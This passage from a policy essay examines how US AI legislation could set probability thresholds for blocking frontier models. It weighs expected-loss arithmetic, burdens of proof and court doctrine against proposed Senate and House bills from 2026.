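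Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction, and adopt policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, asks how much restrictions would increase the risk and what range Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Declining to give a probability makes the judgment about likelihood harder to see but doesn't remove it.

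Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so a government that does nothing needs no estimate. This is probably the crux. Someone at risk from a company's model can also say that the state is exposing her to danger based on a belief she reasonably rejects, that the model is safe. The principle about freedom doesn't show whose belief should give way.

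Their preferred test is also stricter than it sounds. The reporting rule in the earlier example breaks even at a risk of 0.1%, so if the risk is negligible, the rule would need another benefit to justify it, perhaps reducing fraud.

Hickman also argues that numbers help people learn from events, but Hickman's example contains a mistake. One person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the other at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and the second sees an 80% chance. In Hickman's example, the first person's estimate of extinction rises to 1 in 1,000 if the attack happens. But an event that someone gave a 1% chance can raise any of that person's other probabilities at most a hundredfold, so the estimate could reach only 1 in 10,000. The second person's could reach at most 12.5%. Readers can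 find this mistake only because Hickman used numbers, and the argument still holds after the correction, since the person who was more surprised should change their estimate more.

### A power to block a model

The argument matters most when the government can stop a product. In September 2026, US senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most advanced AI models. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have a "duty of care" to design products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of models "deemed unsafe", and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were also considering letting the commerce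 secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

As of 14 September, negotiators on the Senate AI bill had not settled how far the power to block models would go and had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so nobody outside the talks knows what "unsafe" would mean. The definition could resemble the one in a House draft from June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft uses California's phrase, "a foreseeable and material risk", and its thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage.

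Suppose that blocking a model for a year would cost the public $5 billion in lost benefits, and that the catastrophe the model might cause would cost $1,000 billion. Blocking is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe that year is above 0.5%. The table shows what four possible standards would allow.

| Standard for blocking | Risk of one in a million | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
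| "Could cause a catastrophe" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Foreseeable and material risk" | Probably not allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Risk above 0.5% | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Catastrophe more likely than not | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

At one in a million, the expected loss from releasing the model is $1 million, so under the "could" standard the government may spend $5 billion to avoid it. At 2%, the expected loss is $20 billion, and under the "more likely than not" standard the government must accept that loss. Only the 0.5% standard gives the right answer in all three cases, but that is because the costs in the example are known.

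Read literally, "could" would let the government block any frontier model, and a company could win in court only by proving that a catastrophe was impossible. Officials would block some models and allow others, and the law would give them no grounds for choosing. An administration could lawfully delay a model from a company it disliked and approve a competitor's.

If Congress writes "could" into a law, judges might not read the word literally. In *Benzene*, the justices added the word "significant" to their reading of a law partly because they doubted that Congress had meant to give an agency sweeping power over industry. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. A court would therefore probably end up deciding how much risk is enough, despite knowing less about AI than either side.

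A law that states a probability limit must also settle who has to prove their case and how sure they have to be. Suppose ten government testers assess a model, and six put the risk at 0.1% and four at 3%. The average is 1.26%, well above the 0.5% limit, so a government that minimised expected loss would block the model. But most of the testers think the risk is below 0.5%, so if officials had to show that it was more likely than not above the limit, they would fail and the model would stay on the market. If the developer instead had to provide clear and convincing proof that the risk was below 0.5%, the developer would fail and the model would be kept off the market.

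A short hold needs much less justification than a long ban. In the example, a one-month hold would cost about $0.4 billion. If a month of testing would find and fix half the danger, the hold would be worthwhile at any risk above about 0.08%, a sixth of the threshold for a year-long ban. A statute could therefore allow a brief hold on suggestive evidence of the kind the court accepted in *Ethyl*, and require a finding of significant risk, with a figure, before a longer one. The government would have to finish its tests in time, and the statute would have to limit renewals so that repeated short holds didn't become a ban.

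Few of the people pressing for federal rules have asked for the rules to state a number. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to the Senate to demand binding standards set by the government (ARI, 2026). Their letter describes "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", using a stronger word for catastrophic risks than for existential ones, but gives no probability for either. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants heightened review for systems that show dangerous capabilities, which is another capability threshold.

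The executive branch may already have something like the power to block new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's arrangements for reviewing them as a de facto licensing system. In mid-October the administration still hadn't published the framework behind it, so the public couldn't tell which models it covered or what level of risk would stop one.

Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported on 29 September that negotiations over the Senate bill were at a standstill. Cruz said that, without a bipartisan agreement, any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

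Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will take over the majority in January. The coalition is Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 53 for lacking "clear and objective thresholds".
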